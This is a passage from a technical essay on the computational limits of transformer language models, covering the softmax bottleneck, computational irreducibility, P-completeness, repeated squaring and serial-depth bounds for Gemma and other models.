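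The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the network's parameters. The network's operations are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is too. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the prompts, for instance by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore give the prompts different vectors with probability one. Gradient steps cannot map a set with volume into a set with none, so training preserves this property.

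Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, appended every vocabulary token to each in turn, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions, and rounding the parameters of several models to 4 bits produced no collisions either. Their algorithm recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the vectors at all positions by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. They leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last vector alone.

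A network can give every prompt a different vector without remembering the prompt in a useful way. The theorem holds even before training, when the network's predictions are worthless. It also assumes exact arithmetic, in which a single real number can hold unlimited information. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has only 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this once prompts reach about 3,950 tokens, so some of them must share a vector. Most of those prompts are gibberish, however, and the tests show that collisions among ordinary prompts are very rare, if they happen at all.

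Even a difference that survives rounding may have little or no effect on the prediction. Suppose two stories differ only in whether the first page gives the heroine blue or green eyes, and both end with "Her eyes were". Call their last vectors h and h′. A token with stored vector w has the score w·h in the first story and w·h′ in the second. These scores differ by w·(h − h′), which is at most the length of w times the distance between h and h′. If that distance is tiny, or the difference points in a direction that hardly affects the scores of "blue" and "green", the two predictions are practically the same. To prevent this, earlier layers must amplify the difference and turn it in the right direction, and the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

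### One number for three words

Stack the last vectors of all contexts as the rows of a matrix H, and the stored vectors of all tokens as the rows of a matrix W. The scores, which researchers call logits, are then the entries of HWᵀ. To get log-probabilities, the network subtracts from each row the logarithm of that row's normalizing sum. If z is the column of these logarithms and **1** is a column of ones,

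$$\log P=HW^{\top}-z\mathbf 1^{\top},\qquad \operatorname{rank}(\log P)\le d+1$$

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of fixed rows whose weighted sums can produce all its rows. HWᵀ has rank at most d because H has only d columns, and the subtraction adds at most one. The log-probabilities for any number of contexts are therefore weighted sums of the same d + 1 patterns over the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues described this limit in 2018 as the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns scores into probabilities. They proposed mixing several softmax outputs to get around it.

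The smallest interesting case has d = 1 and three tokens. Let the stored numbers be 1 for "delicious", 0 for "expensive" and −1 for "bland". After "The food was", the network can vary only the single number h:

| h | delicious | expensive | bland |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

"Expensive" can never be the most likely word on its own. Changing the stored numbers does not help, because the token with the largest number gets the highest score whenever h is positive, and the one with the smallest number does whenever h is negative. The network also cannot split its probability between "delicious" and "bland" while ruling out "expensive", since the first two get equal scores only when h = 0, which makes all three scores equal. Now suppose that a rave review, a complaint about prices and a bad review should each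 give a different word 80% probability and the other two 10% each. The matrix of log-probabilities then has rank three, but a network with d = 1 can only produce a matrix of rank two or less.

With d = 2, the token vectors can be placed around a circle, so that a state pointing at any one of them gives that token the highest score. Lengthening the state raises the token's probability from an even share toward certainty, so the most likely token can have exactly the right probability. This works for a vocabulary of any size, and Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the same is possible for any width of two or more. With 100,000 tokens on one circle, though, neighbours are so close together that the state would have to be billions of times as long as the token vectors to separate their probabilities. Here too, a real network may be unable to do what is possible in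 exact arithmetic.

A network needs more width to share probability among several tokens. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that an output layer can come arbitrarily close to an even split over every possible set of k tokens if and only if its width is at least 2k. Widths of 1,000 to 10,000 are therefore enough for even splits among 500 to 5,000 tokens. Not every possible set occurs in human text, so a narrower network may be able to represent the sets that do.

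Multiplying scores is also less restrictive than averaging d fixed distributions. An average can give a token 99% probability only if at least one of the d distributions gives it at least 99%, so at most d tokens could ever be that likely. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) compares the two designs and argues that averaging is more restrictive for language, where next-token distributions are often sharply peaked.

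### Whether low rank costs accuracy

Someone who collects enough complete logit vectors from a real model can compute their low rank and infer the model's width from it. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) cites work that used this bottleneck to extract information about models behind commercial interfaces. The paper's own method finds low-rank structure in logits over whole sequences of tokens, without using the weights.

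In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested whether text needs a higher rank than the models have, using the Pythia models, whose training data are public. He took about 84,000 contexts from the data and counted which tokens followed each. He then fitted these distributions using only a softmax output layer of width 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and let the vector for each context take any value. This fit matched the counts far more closely than even the largest trained model, which has 12 billion parameters. So on this sample, something other than the output layer's rank keeps the models' predictions from matching the counts.

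Random variation in training is not the main reason either, because in the two larger sizes for which Izzo compared separate training runs, the models were closer to each other than to the counts. Part of the gap may not be an error, since counts after a rare context poorly estimate how people would continue it. But the models also did badly on frequent contexts with many plausible continuations, where the counts are reliable. This looks like the effect expected from the theorem about even splits, but the free fit suggests that the width was sufficient for the contexts in the sample.

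The 84,000 contexts are a small sample compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions the models made in training. Each context also had its own 2,560 adjustable numbers. Izzo notes that these contexts occur about 254 billion times in the data, but repeats of a context add no new rows to the matrix. He leaves open whether the rank stays low with more contexts.

A narrow output layer may still do harm during training, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) treats as a second softmax bottleneck. After each prediction, training computes how the score of every token should change. To adjust the rest of the network, this vector of perhaps 100,000 corrections has to pass back through the output layer, which reduces it to d numbers. In five families of models, Godey and Artzi found that the part lost had 95–99% of the length of the full vector.

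A loss of that size is less serious than it sounds, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles. By Pythagoras, a vector whose lost part has 98% of its length still keeps a part with 20% of its length. The lost part also consists entirely of score changes that no adjustment of the state could have produced.

Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The loss fell with every increase in rank, and the highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss after a sixteenth of the training text. A lower rank both slows learning and restricts the output, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two effects.

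Godey and Artzi also invented a language in which every text repeats one random token, so predicting it takes almost no memory. A transformer of width 576 can represent this language almost perfectly with a vocabulary of any size, but training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest, 131,072 tokens, no learning rate they tried worked properly. In the samples they print, the model repeats its token without error when the vocabulary has 16,384 tokens, 28 times the width, but makes mistakes at 32,768, 57 times the width. A model of width 4,096 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a ratio of 24, which is just on the safe side if the ratio determines when mistakes appear. The experiment did not test this because it used only one width.

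## Computations that cannot be shortened

A network may hold every fact and rule that a prediction depends on and still miss the answer, because working it out takes too many steps in a row. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, and it differs from the total amount of work. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares a pile of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes as much work as the whole pile. Extra people can finish the pile sooner by filling in squares independently, but they help little with the hard puzzle because each square depends on others.

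### Three tasks of a thousand steps

The parity of 1,000 bits is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. One person can compute it in 1,000 steps by going through the bits in order and flipping a running answer at every 1. Alternatively, 500 helpers can each take two neighbouring bits and write down 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Then 250 helpers do the same with those results, and so on. Each round roughly halves the list, so the answer is ready after ten rounds, though the total work is about the same.

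Another example is a row of five cups shuffled 1,000 times, with a written instruction for each shuffle. The order of the shuffles matters, so counting does not work here. Two successive shuffles have the same effect as one, and there are only 120 possible rearrangements (permutations) of five objects. Helpers can therefore merge neighbouring pairs, keep the results in order, and again finish in ten rounds.

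The last task uses a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. The task is to apply the widely used SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long, to some starting text, then to its own output, and so on 1,000 times. Pairs of steps can still be merged in principle, because applying the function twice is itself a function. But nobody knows how to compute the merged step faster than two single steps, except by looking up the result in a table with a row for each of the 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible inputs.

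| Task | Steps in order | Rounds when pairs are merged | What a merged pair must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 10 | one bit |
| 1,000 shuffles of five cups | 1,000 | 10 | one of 120 rearrangements |
| 1,000 applications of a hash | 1,000 | no saving known | an output for each of 2²⁵⁶ inputs |

### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

Processes like the repeated hash are best known as computationally irreducible, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) applies it to any process whose outcome can be found only by simulating the process or watching it. Wolfram argues that a predictor can take a shortcut only if its computations are more sophisticated than those of the system it predicts. Some systems are universal, meaning that with a suitable starting state they can carry out any computation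 a computer can. No predictor is more sophisticated than that, so there is no general shortcut for predicting a universal system.

In 1965 Hartmanis and Stearns proved part of this by showing that some computations of t steps cannot be done in far fewer total steps by any method. If a program could predict any program's answer in much less time than that program takes to run, someone could build a program that predicts its own answer and then gives the opposite one, which is a contradiction. The theorem limits total work, but it leaves open whether many processors could share that work and finish in far fewer rounds, as the helpers do with parity.

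Wolfram presents his wider claim, that irreducibility is common in nature, as a conjecture. His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule based only on nearby cells. In the caption to his pictures of seven automata, he describes the last four as "probably" irreducible.

The step from universality to irreducibility also needs more care than the 1985 paper gives it, as the automaton Rule 110 shows. Rule 110 updates a row of 0s and 1s. A 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells stay the same (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Cook had shown earlier that Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, but researchers assumed at first that the imitation took exponentially many steps. In that case a million steps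 of the automaton might reproduce only about twenty steps of the machine, and universality would not have ruled out a predictor that skips almost all of the million. Neary and Woods later showed that the number of steps is only polynomial, meaning that it is bounded by a fixed power of the number of machine steps imitated.

### P-completeness

Complexity theory has an exact version of the question of whether extra processors help. P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. Parity and the cups problem are both in NC.

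Sorting can also be done in parallel, although the usual methods look sequential. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) assigns one processor to every pair of items. For 1,000 items, a million processors make all the comparisons in one round. About ten more rounds of adding in pairs then count how many items rank below each item, which gives its place in the list. Failing to see a parallel method is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

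P-completeness is better evidence. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. A basic example is working out the output of a given logic circuit for given inputs. If anyone found a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem, every problem in P would have one, and NC would equal P. Researchers have proved that certain problems are P-complete, but nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside NC. The claim that P-complete problems have no fast parallel solution is a conjecture, based on the failure of many researchers to find one for any of a long list of such problems.

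Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, and *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) describes Rule 110 as the simplest cellular automaton for which anyone has shown this. Liu and colleagues conclude that finding a later cell of Rule 110 means simulating every step in sequence. P-completeness does not prove that, even if NC and P differ. The problem could lie outside NC and still allow a method that predicts t steps in about √t parallel rounds, such as a million steps in a thousand rounds.

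*Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* examines how much parallel computation can speed up the prediction of lattice gases, in which particles hop along a grid and collide by fixed rules. It shows that no parallel method can predict t steps in much less than √t time, unless every problem in P allows a power-law speed-up. The result leaves open where the minimum time lies between √t and t, while Wolfram's irreducibility would put it close to t.

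Liu and colleagues make irreducibility precise for machine learning by defining a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside the parallel class, which they call TC. They hypothesize that predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many bodies, making sequential decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial, and they state that this assumes TC is smaller than P. Their definition also includes problems outside P, which are difficult because of the amount of work they require, not the order in which it must be done.

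A more important limitation for language models is that these classes describe a problem's hardest cases. A problem can be P-complete even if a parallel shortcut works for most of the instances people write about.

### Repeated squaring

Cryptographers need problems that are slow in typical cases too. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a set time had passed. Making the reader search for a key doesn't work, since a thousand computers search a thousand times as fast. They chose repeated squaring instead. The reader starts with a number a and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder on division by n, to get

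$$a^{2^t} \bmod n .$$

The number n is the product of two large primes, p and q, which the maker of the puzzle keeps secret.

Merging the steps gives a single exponent, 2^t. This exponent has about t binary digits, so the usual way of raising a number to a power still takes about t squarings. But anyone who knows p and q can first replace 2^t with its remainder when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 7, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 1,000, then n is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. Dividing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by 60 leaves 16, which takes about ten squarings to find. Four more squarings give 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and dividing this by 77 leaves the answer, 9. The whole calculation takes about 14 squarings instead of 1,000.

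With primes this small, a patient reader would find a shortcut anyway, because the remainders soon repeat (4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on). Large primes make the cycle far too long to find. Pietrzak's *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* gives typical sizes of 2,048 bits for n and up to 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, for t. The maker of such a puzzle needs roughly 2,000 squarings. The length of the calculation therefore depends on whether the person doing it knows p and q, and finding them from n is the factoring problem.

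Rivest and colleagues say only that repeated squaring "seems" intrinsically sequential and that they know of no obvious way to parallelize it to any large degree. Pietrzak likewise calls the need for t squarings in a row a conjecture. This conjecture is stronger than NC ≠ P. If every problem in P had a fast parallel solution, repeated squaring would have one too, so proving that it has none would also prove NC ≠ P.

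In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle of this kind. According to *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017), he designed it to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot had solved it by 2019, and a team solved it after him. Rivest congratulated them in his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. The puzzle fixes the number of squarings, so a faster computer can solve it in less time, as Rivest and colleagues had warned.

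### Logical depth

For any single question, there is a program that just prints the answer. Irreducibility and P-completeness are defined over a whole family of inputs to avoid this trivial case. The physicist Charles Bennett applied the idea to a single object, such as one text, by counting the program's length as well as its running time.

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could itself be compressed by at least s bits. A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no program that produces it is much shorter than the string itself, and a program that contains the string can print it quickly.

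Suppose a table lists every millionth result of a repeated hash, 10,000 results in all. A program of perhaps a few thousand bits can generate the table, but it has to run the hash ten billion times. Storing the whole table in the program avoids this work but takes 2.56 million bits. Each 256-bit result stored saves a million applications of the hash, so if the hash has no shortcut, halving the running time takes about 1.28 million bits of storage. Depth therefore measures how far storage can substitute for computation, a trade-off that applies to any network of fixed size.

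In Bennett's terms, one such result is shallow by itself, because a program that just prints its 256 bits is about as short as any program that contains the hash function. But the result is deep relative to the hash function and the starting text, because every short program that computes it from them is slow.

Bennett proved a "slow growth law" from this definition. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process does so only with low probability. A forward pass is a fast process, so it can reliably produce a deep table only if the parameters or the prompt are already deep.

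Proving that a given process creates great depth is much harder. Bennett points out that nobody can exhibit a system that provably generates depth greater than a polynomial in the memory it uses. Doing so would require proving that some problems solvable with little memory need more than polynomial time, which is another open question.

### What is still predictable, and what a network can learn

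All of these notions concern exact answers. Rule 110, started from a single 1, produces these first six rows:

```
     1
    11
   111
  1101
 11111
110001
```

The rightmost 1 never changes, because the cell to its right is always 0. The pattern gains one cell on the left at every step. By the same reasoning, any starting pattern w cells wide grows to w + t cells after t steps, with a 1 at each end. We can therefore calculate the width after a million steps without simulating them, although predicting the cells in between is P-complete in general.

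Wolfram calls such cases "pockets of computational reducibility" in a 2024 essay that *Computational irreducibility and the limits to AI* (2024) quotes. He holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them and that science mostly works inside them. But even coarse questions can be hard to answer. A pattern in Rule 110 never dies out, by the argument above, yet for some other automata no procedure can decide in general whether a given pattern will die out. The only feature of a good hash function's output that takes little computation to predict is its format, such as 64 hexadecimal digits. A predictor can use this format to assign equal probability to the 16 possible values of each digit, but its loss is still four bits per digit.

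In an essay on how ChatGPT works, Wolfram (2023) argues that learnability conflicts with irreducibility, because learning compresses data by exploiting regularities and irreducibility limits what regularities there are. A network could memorize many examples of what a program does, and might find patterns that let it generalize a little, but nothing would guarantee that it got the next case right. He also proposes that the more fully a system uses its capacity to compute, the harder it is to train.

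The argument is informal. Its first part is true by definition, because no amount of training can give a network a shortcut that does not exist. But the tradeoff between irreducible computation and ease of training does not follow. Rule 110 has only eight cases, one for each combination of a cell and its two neighbours, and a network could learn all eight from a few printed rows. Even if there is no way to jump a million rows ahead, a system that has learned the single step and can repeat it as often as necessary can carry out the irreducible computation and still be easy to train.

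### Where such results appear in text

Wolfram takes the success of language models as a sign that writing an essay is computationally shallower than people had thought. Ordinary prose probably contains few results of long calculations. Technical text contains many more, because people paste in what their computers produced. Programming tutorials show a program and then its output, which may be a single number from a loop that ran a million times. Scientific papers include tables of simulation results.

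Whether these results test computation depends on what else is in the text. For example, a download page may list a file's SHA-256 checksum so that users can verify their copy. SHA-256 processes a file in blocks of 64 bytes, and each block's calculation depends on the previous result, so the checksum of a 64-kilobyte script takes about a thousand sequential steps. If the page prints the whole script, the checksum is fully determined, and a predictor that cannot do the calculation loses 256 bits. This equals the unpredictable part of about 100 tokens of average text, at the 2.6 bits per token from the corrected fit. If the page only names a famous release, the checksum is a fact the predictor must have stored. If the page doesn't print the file and nobody else has seen it, the predictor is missing context, and more computation wouldn't help. The same is often true of simulation tables, since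 papers seldom print the full code and settings.

The moves in a chess game are people's choices, so even an ideal predictor can only partly predict them. Some game records also include a chess program's evaluation of each position, which may come from a search through millions of continuations. If the record names the program and its settings, the position determines the evaluation. Many processors can share much of the search, so the obstacle to computing the evaluation is mostly the total amount of work and only partly the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

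A long calculation is much easier to predict when the text shows the intermediate results. Liu and colleagues argue that, for video, a model that tracks every object's position and motion needs to compute only one step of physics to predict the next frame, but a model that has lost this information must simulate every step since its last reliable observation. Similarly, when a loan table lists the balance for every month, a model can compute each balance from the previous one by adding interest and subtracting the payment.

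If the table gives only the balance after a year, a predictor can still get close with the standard formula for compound interest. At half a percent a month, rounding each month's interest to the nearest cent changes the final balance by at most about six cents. The formula therefore gives nearly all the digits in a few operations, but the surest way to get the last digit right is to calculate each of the twelve months in order.

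## How much step-by-step computation fits in one forward pass

Calculating twelve monthly loan balances takes about three dozen operations, each of which needs the result of the one before. A network that predicts the last balance directly must fit them all into one forward pass. The stack of layers limits how many sequential steps are available, because each layer works from the vectors of the layer below and information never moves back down. A longer prompt adds more vectors to each layer but barely lengthens the path from the bottom of the stack to the top.

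### Counting the steps in a layer

The number of layers is a crude measure of serial depth, because network designs differ in how much sequential computation each layer does. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat the network as a circuit of simple gates. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger of them, or apply a fixed function to a single number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

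The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, a neuron has only one input, so it needs one multiplication and one replacement, which makes 2 steps.
- In the second, it does four multiplications at once, adds the four products in two rounds of pairs, and does the replacement, which makes 4 steps.
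- The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, which makes 3 steps.

The total depth is 9. With 4,000 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, the sums would take 12 rounds instead of two, and the total depth would be 29. A thousandfold increase in width therefore roughly triples the depth.

The same counting works for a transformer of width D that reads T tokens. Computing the query, key and value vectors means adding up D products, which takes about log₂ D rounds. So does each step of the small network that processes every position separately. Attention also has to add up numbers from all T positions, once to make the weights sum to one and once to combine the values, and each of these sums takes about log₂ T rounds. Everything else in the layer takes a fixed number of steps. For L layers,

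$$\text{serial depth}\;\le\;L\,(a\log_2 T+b\log_2 D+c),$$

where a, b and c are constants that depend on the design. The depth is therefore of order L(log T + log D).

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the constants for a standard transformer as a = 1, b = 4 and c = 17, with the logarithms rounded up. For the 40-layer model of width 3,584 that Hoffmann and colleagues list, the formula gives 40 × (11 + 48 + 17) = 3,040 steps with 2,048 tokens of text. With a thousand times as much text, it gives 3,440, only 13% more. Doubling the number of layers would double the number of steps.

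### Depths of actual models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked through the architecture of Google's Gemma 3 models by hand to bound their depth. The 1-billion-parameter version has a depth of at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for a text of T tokens. At its maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490, or about 170 steps for each of its 26 layers. The factor of 8 is small because only four layers attend to the whole text, while the others attend to just the last 512 tokens. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter version is 11,662.

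The paper also provides a program that calculates such bounds automatically. Its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, partly because it counts separately some additions that a better circuit would merge. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran this program on Google's newer models with 256,000 tokens of context.

| Model | Method | Upper bound on depth |
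|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | by hand | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 27B | by hand | 11,662 |
| Gemma 3 27B | program | 14,856 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | program | 8,978 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | program | 10,886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | program | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | program | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between revisions readable | program | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, 48 revisions in a row | program | 608,016 |

Gemma 4 31B is slightly shallower than Gemma 3 27B by the program's count, although it is larger and newer. The deepest ordinary Gemma 4 model has fewer parameters than the 31B.

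DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token at a time. It passes both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. Engels and colleagues give two figures because their measure restarts from zero at any state that people can read, and it is debatable whether these intermediate states are readable. Only the higher figure is relevant to how many steps can precede an answer. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so a typical depth is about a third of 608,016.

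All these figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. They also depend on what counts as one step. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Several operations can then merge into one gate, so their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490.

Some of a network's depth may not be useful. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers adds about 12,200 steps to the depth, by Sheffield and colleagues' count, but it has no learned parameters and could hardly do any reasoning.

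One analysis of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, found that depth grows roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26. A model that uses ten times as many parameters per token is only about 1.8 times as deep. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep scaling their models in the same way, depth will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Companies rarely publish the depth of their closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, released in 2023.

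The previous section's example of applying SHA-256 a thousand times takes 64,000 rounds, because each application has 64 rounds that must run in order. Even if each round took only one step, a network with a depth of 11,662 would finish at most 182 applications. So unless the hash has a shortcut, Gemma 3 27B cannot compute the thousandth result from an arbitrary starting text in one forward pass.

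### Threshold circuits

Complexity theorists ask more generally what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute as its input grows without limit. Their answer uses circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1 or, in another version, if at most k are. The first version computes OR when k = 1, AND when k equals the number of inputs, and a majority vote when k = 3 and there are five inputs.

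TC⁰, the lowest level of the parallel class TC, contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. One simple procedure must also be able to build the circuit for every input length. Without this condition, called uniformity, the right answer for each length could be built into the circuit, and the class would include some problems that no computer program can solve.

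In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that transformers with limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that every number inside the network has on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. For GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, log₂ n is 11, which is roughly in line with the usual 16-bit formats. Threshold gates can add n numbers in a fixed number of rounds regardless of n, whereas adding them in pairs takes log₂ n rounds. The multiplications, divisions and exponentials in a transformer also need only constant depth. Each layer can therefore be simulated by a threshold circuit of constant depth, and so can a stack of any fixed number of layers.

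Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limitation to the fact that transformers process positions in parallel, which makes training practical. They suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits, and call this compromise the parallelism tradeoff.

Earlier proofs that transformers could imitate any computer assumed unlimited precision, which lets a single number hold an entire text. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proves that transformers stay within TC⁰ even if the number of bits of precision grows as any fixed power of the input's length, which is far more precision than any real network has.

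Real networks have less precision than either proof allows, because their number format doesn't change as the text grows. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers that can append blank filler tokens to their input can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if their precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. If precision stays constant, they can solve exactly those in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates.

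AC⁰ provably does not include majority voting, so no transformer with fixed precision can decide at every input length whether most of its input bits are 1. If 500,001 of a million bits are 1, an average over the bits must be accurate to about one part in a million to show that 1s are the majority, which takes about 20 bits of precision. A network without that much precision would still have enough for a text of a few hundred tokens.

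### What is within reach, and what probably is not

Chiang lists basic operations that belong to TC⁰, including adding, multiplying, dividing and comparing long numbers, finding the largest of n numbers, and multiplying n numbers together. Sorting also belongs to TC⁰, because a fixed number of layers of threshold gates can count how many items rank below each one.

A problem in TC⁰ has a suitable circuit, but that circuit may be too large for an ordinary transformer. The parallel work in a layer grows with the square of the text's length, and some circuits in TC⁰ need more gates than that. The filler tokens in Svete and colleagues' theorem add the extra parallel work without adding layers, and they can be blank for this purpose.

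Some problems similar to the operations on Chiang's list may be beyond what a transformer can do in one forward pass. A transformer can check that the brackets match in the formula (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). But working out whether such formulas are true is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a number of rounds proportional to log n. As with P-completeness, if TC⁰ contained this problem, it would contain everything in NC¹. David Barrington proved that tracking the five shuffled cups is also complete for NC¹.

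No one knows whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. With one exception, each claim that a problem cannot be solved in one forward pass depends on a similar unproved separation between complexity classes.

| Problem | No fixed transformer solves it at every length if |
|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false formulas; tracking five shuffled cups | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Deciding whether a path links two points in a network | TC⁰ ≠ LOGSPACE |
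| Deciding whether facts and if-then rules contradict each other; deciding whether a given grammar produces a given string | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies a formula | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | (no assumption needed) |

LOGSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. NP contains those whose solutions are easy to check once found. Each class in the right-hand column includes the ones above it, so a proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would settle all the open rows. The claims lower down are safer because they rely on weaker assumptions. If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, transformers might be able to track the cups at any length but still be unable to check a set of if-then rules, a P-complete problem.

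The permanent of a matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. Merrill and Sabharwal note that Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is outside TC⁰ when the recipe for building the circuits has to be especially simple. Their own theorem allowed more complicated recipes, so they could not apply his result directly. Chiang's theorem places transformers in the class with simple recipes. Together with Allender's result, this proves without any conjecture that no fixed transformer can compute every permanent. We learn little about serial depth from this result, however, because the permanent is believed to be hard because of the number of products.

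### A chain of lookups

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that depth itself matters because adding a layer can make a hard task easy. Their task, sequential function composition, is a chain of table lookups in which each lookup needs the result of the previous one.

Suppose an office manager writes a document with three tables, followed by a question asking which key Ana needs on Tuesday at 3 pm. Table 1 lists each person's team, Table 2 lists the room each team uses on each weekday, and Table 3 lists the key for each room at each hour. Ana is on the Blue team, which uses Room 4 on Tuesdays, and the key for Room 4 at 3 pm is key 17. The tables appear in the order 3, 2, 1, and the question gives Ana's name before the day and hour.

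A transformer with four layers can compute the answer at the last position. The first layer fetches Ana's name, the second finds her team, the third finds the room and the fourth finds the key. A chain of L lookups needs at most L + 1 layers, and the width only has to grow as a power of log n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt.

A narrow network with one fewer layer fails on long enough inputs. Each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the network processes Table 3 before it has any information about Ana, the day or the hour. The computation at the table's positions would have to cover every possible question, and those positions can pass on only a limited number of bits per layer.

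The proof treats the parts of the text as players who exchange messages, with one round of messages per layer. Layer by layer, it constructs a large set of tables that all lead to the same messages. Some of the tables left in the set after the last layer require different answers to the same question, but the final position has received the same information for each of them, so it must answer wrongly for at least one.

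This argument depends on the reading order. If every position could attend to the whole text, as in encoder networks, about log L layers would be enough, because neighbouring tables could merge in pairs, much like the cup shuffles.

The theorem says that a network with L layers cannot solve the task when

$$H\,d\,p\;\le\;n^{\,2^{-4L}},$$

where H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d is the size of each head and p is the number of bits per number. The size of an L-layer network must therefore grow as a power of n, which is exponentially more than the L + 1 layers need.

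However, the exponent is tiny. For two layers it is 1/256, so with a prompt of a million tokens the theorem excludes only networks for which Hdp is at most 1.06. A layer with a total width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers has Hdp = 65,536. For a network with two such layers, the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least about 10¹²³³ tokens. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but it doesn't limit what any real model can do with a real prompt.

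An earlier result for a single layer applies at more realistic sizes. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that one layer cannot reliably compose two functions once their tables have more entries than the layer has dimensions, which is typically in the hundreds. The argument does not work for two or more layers.

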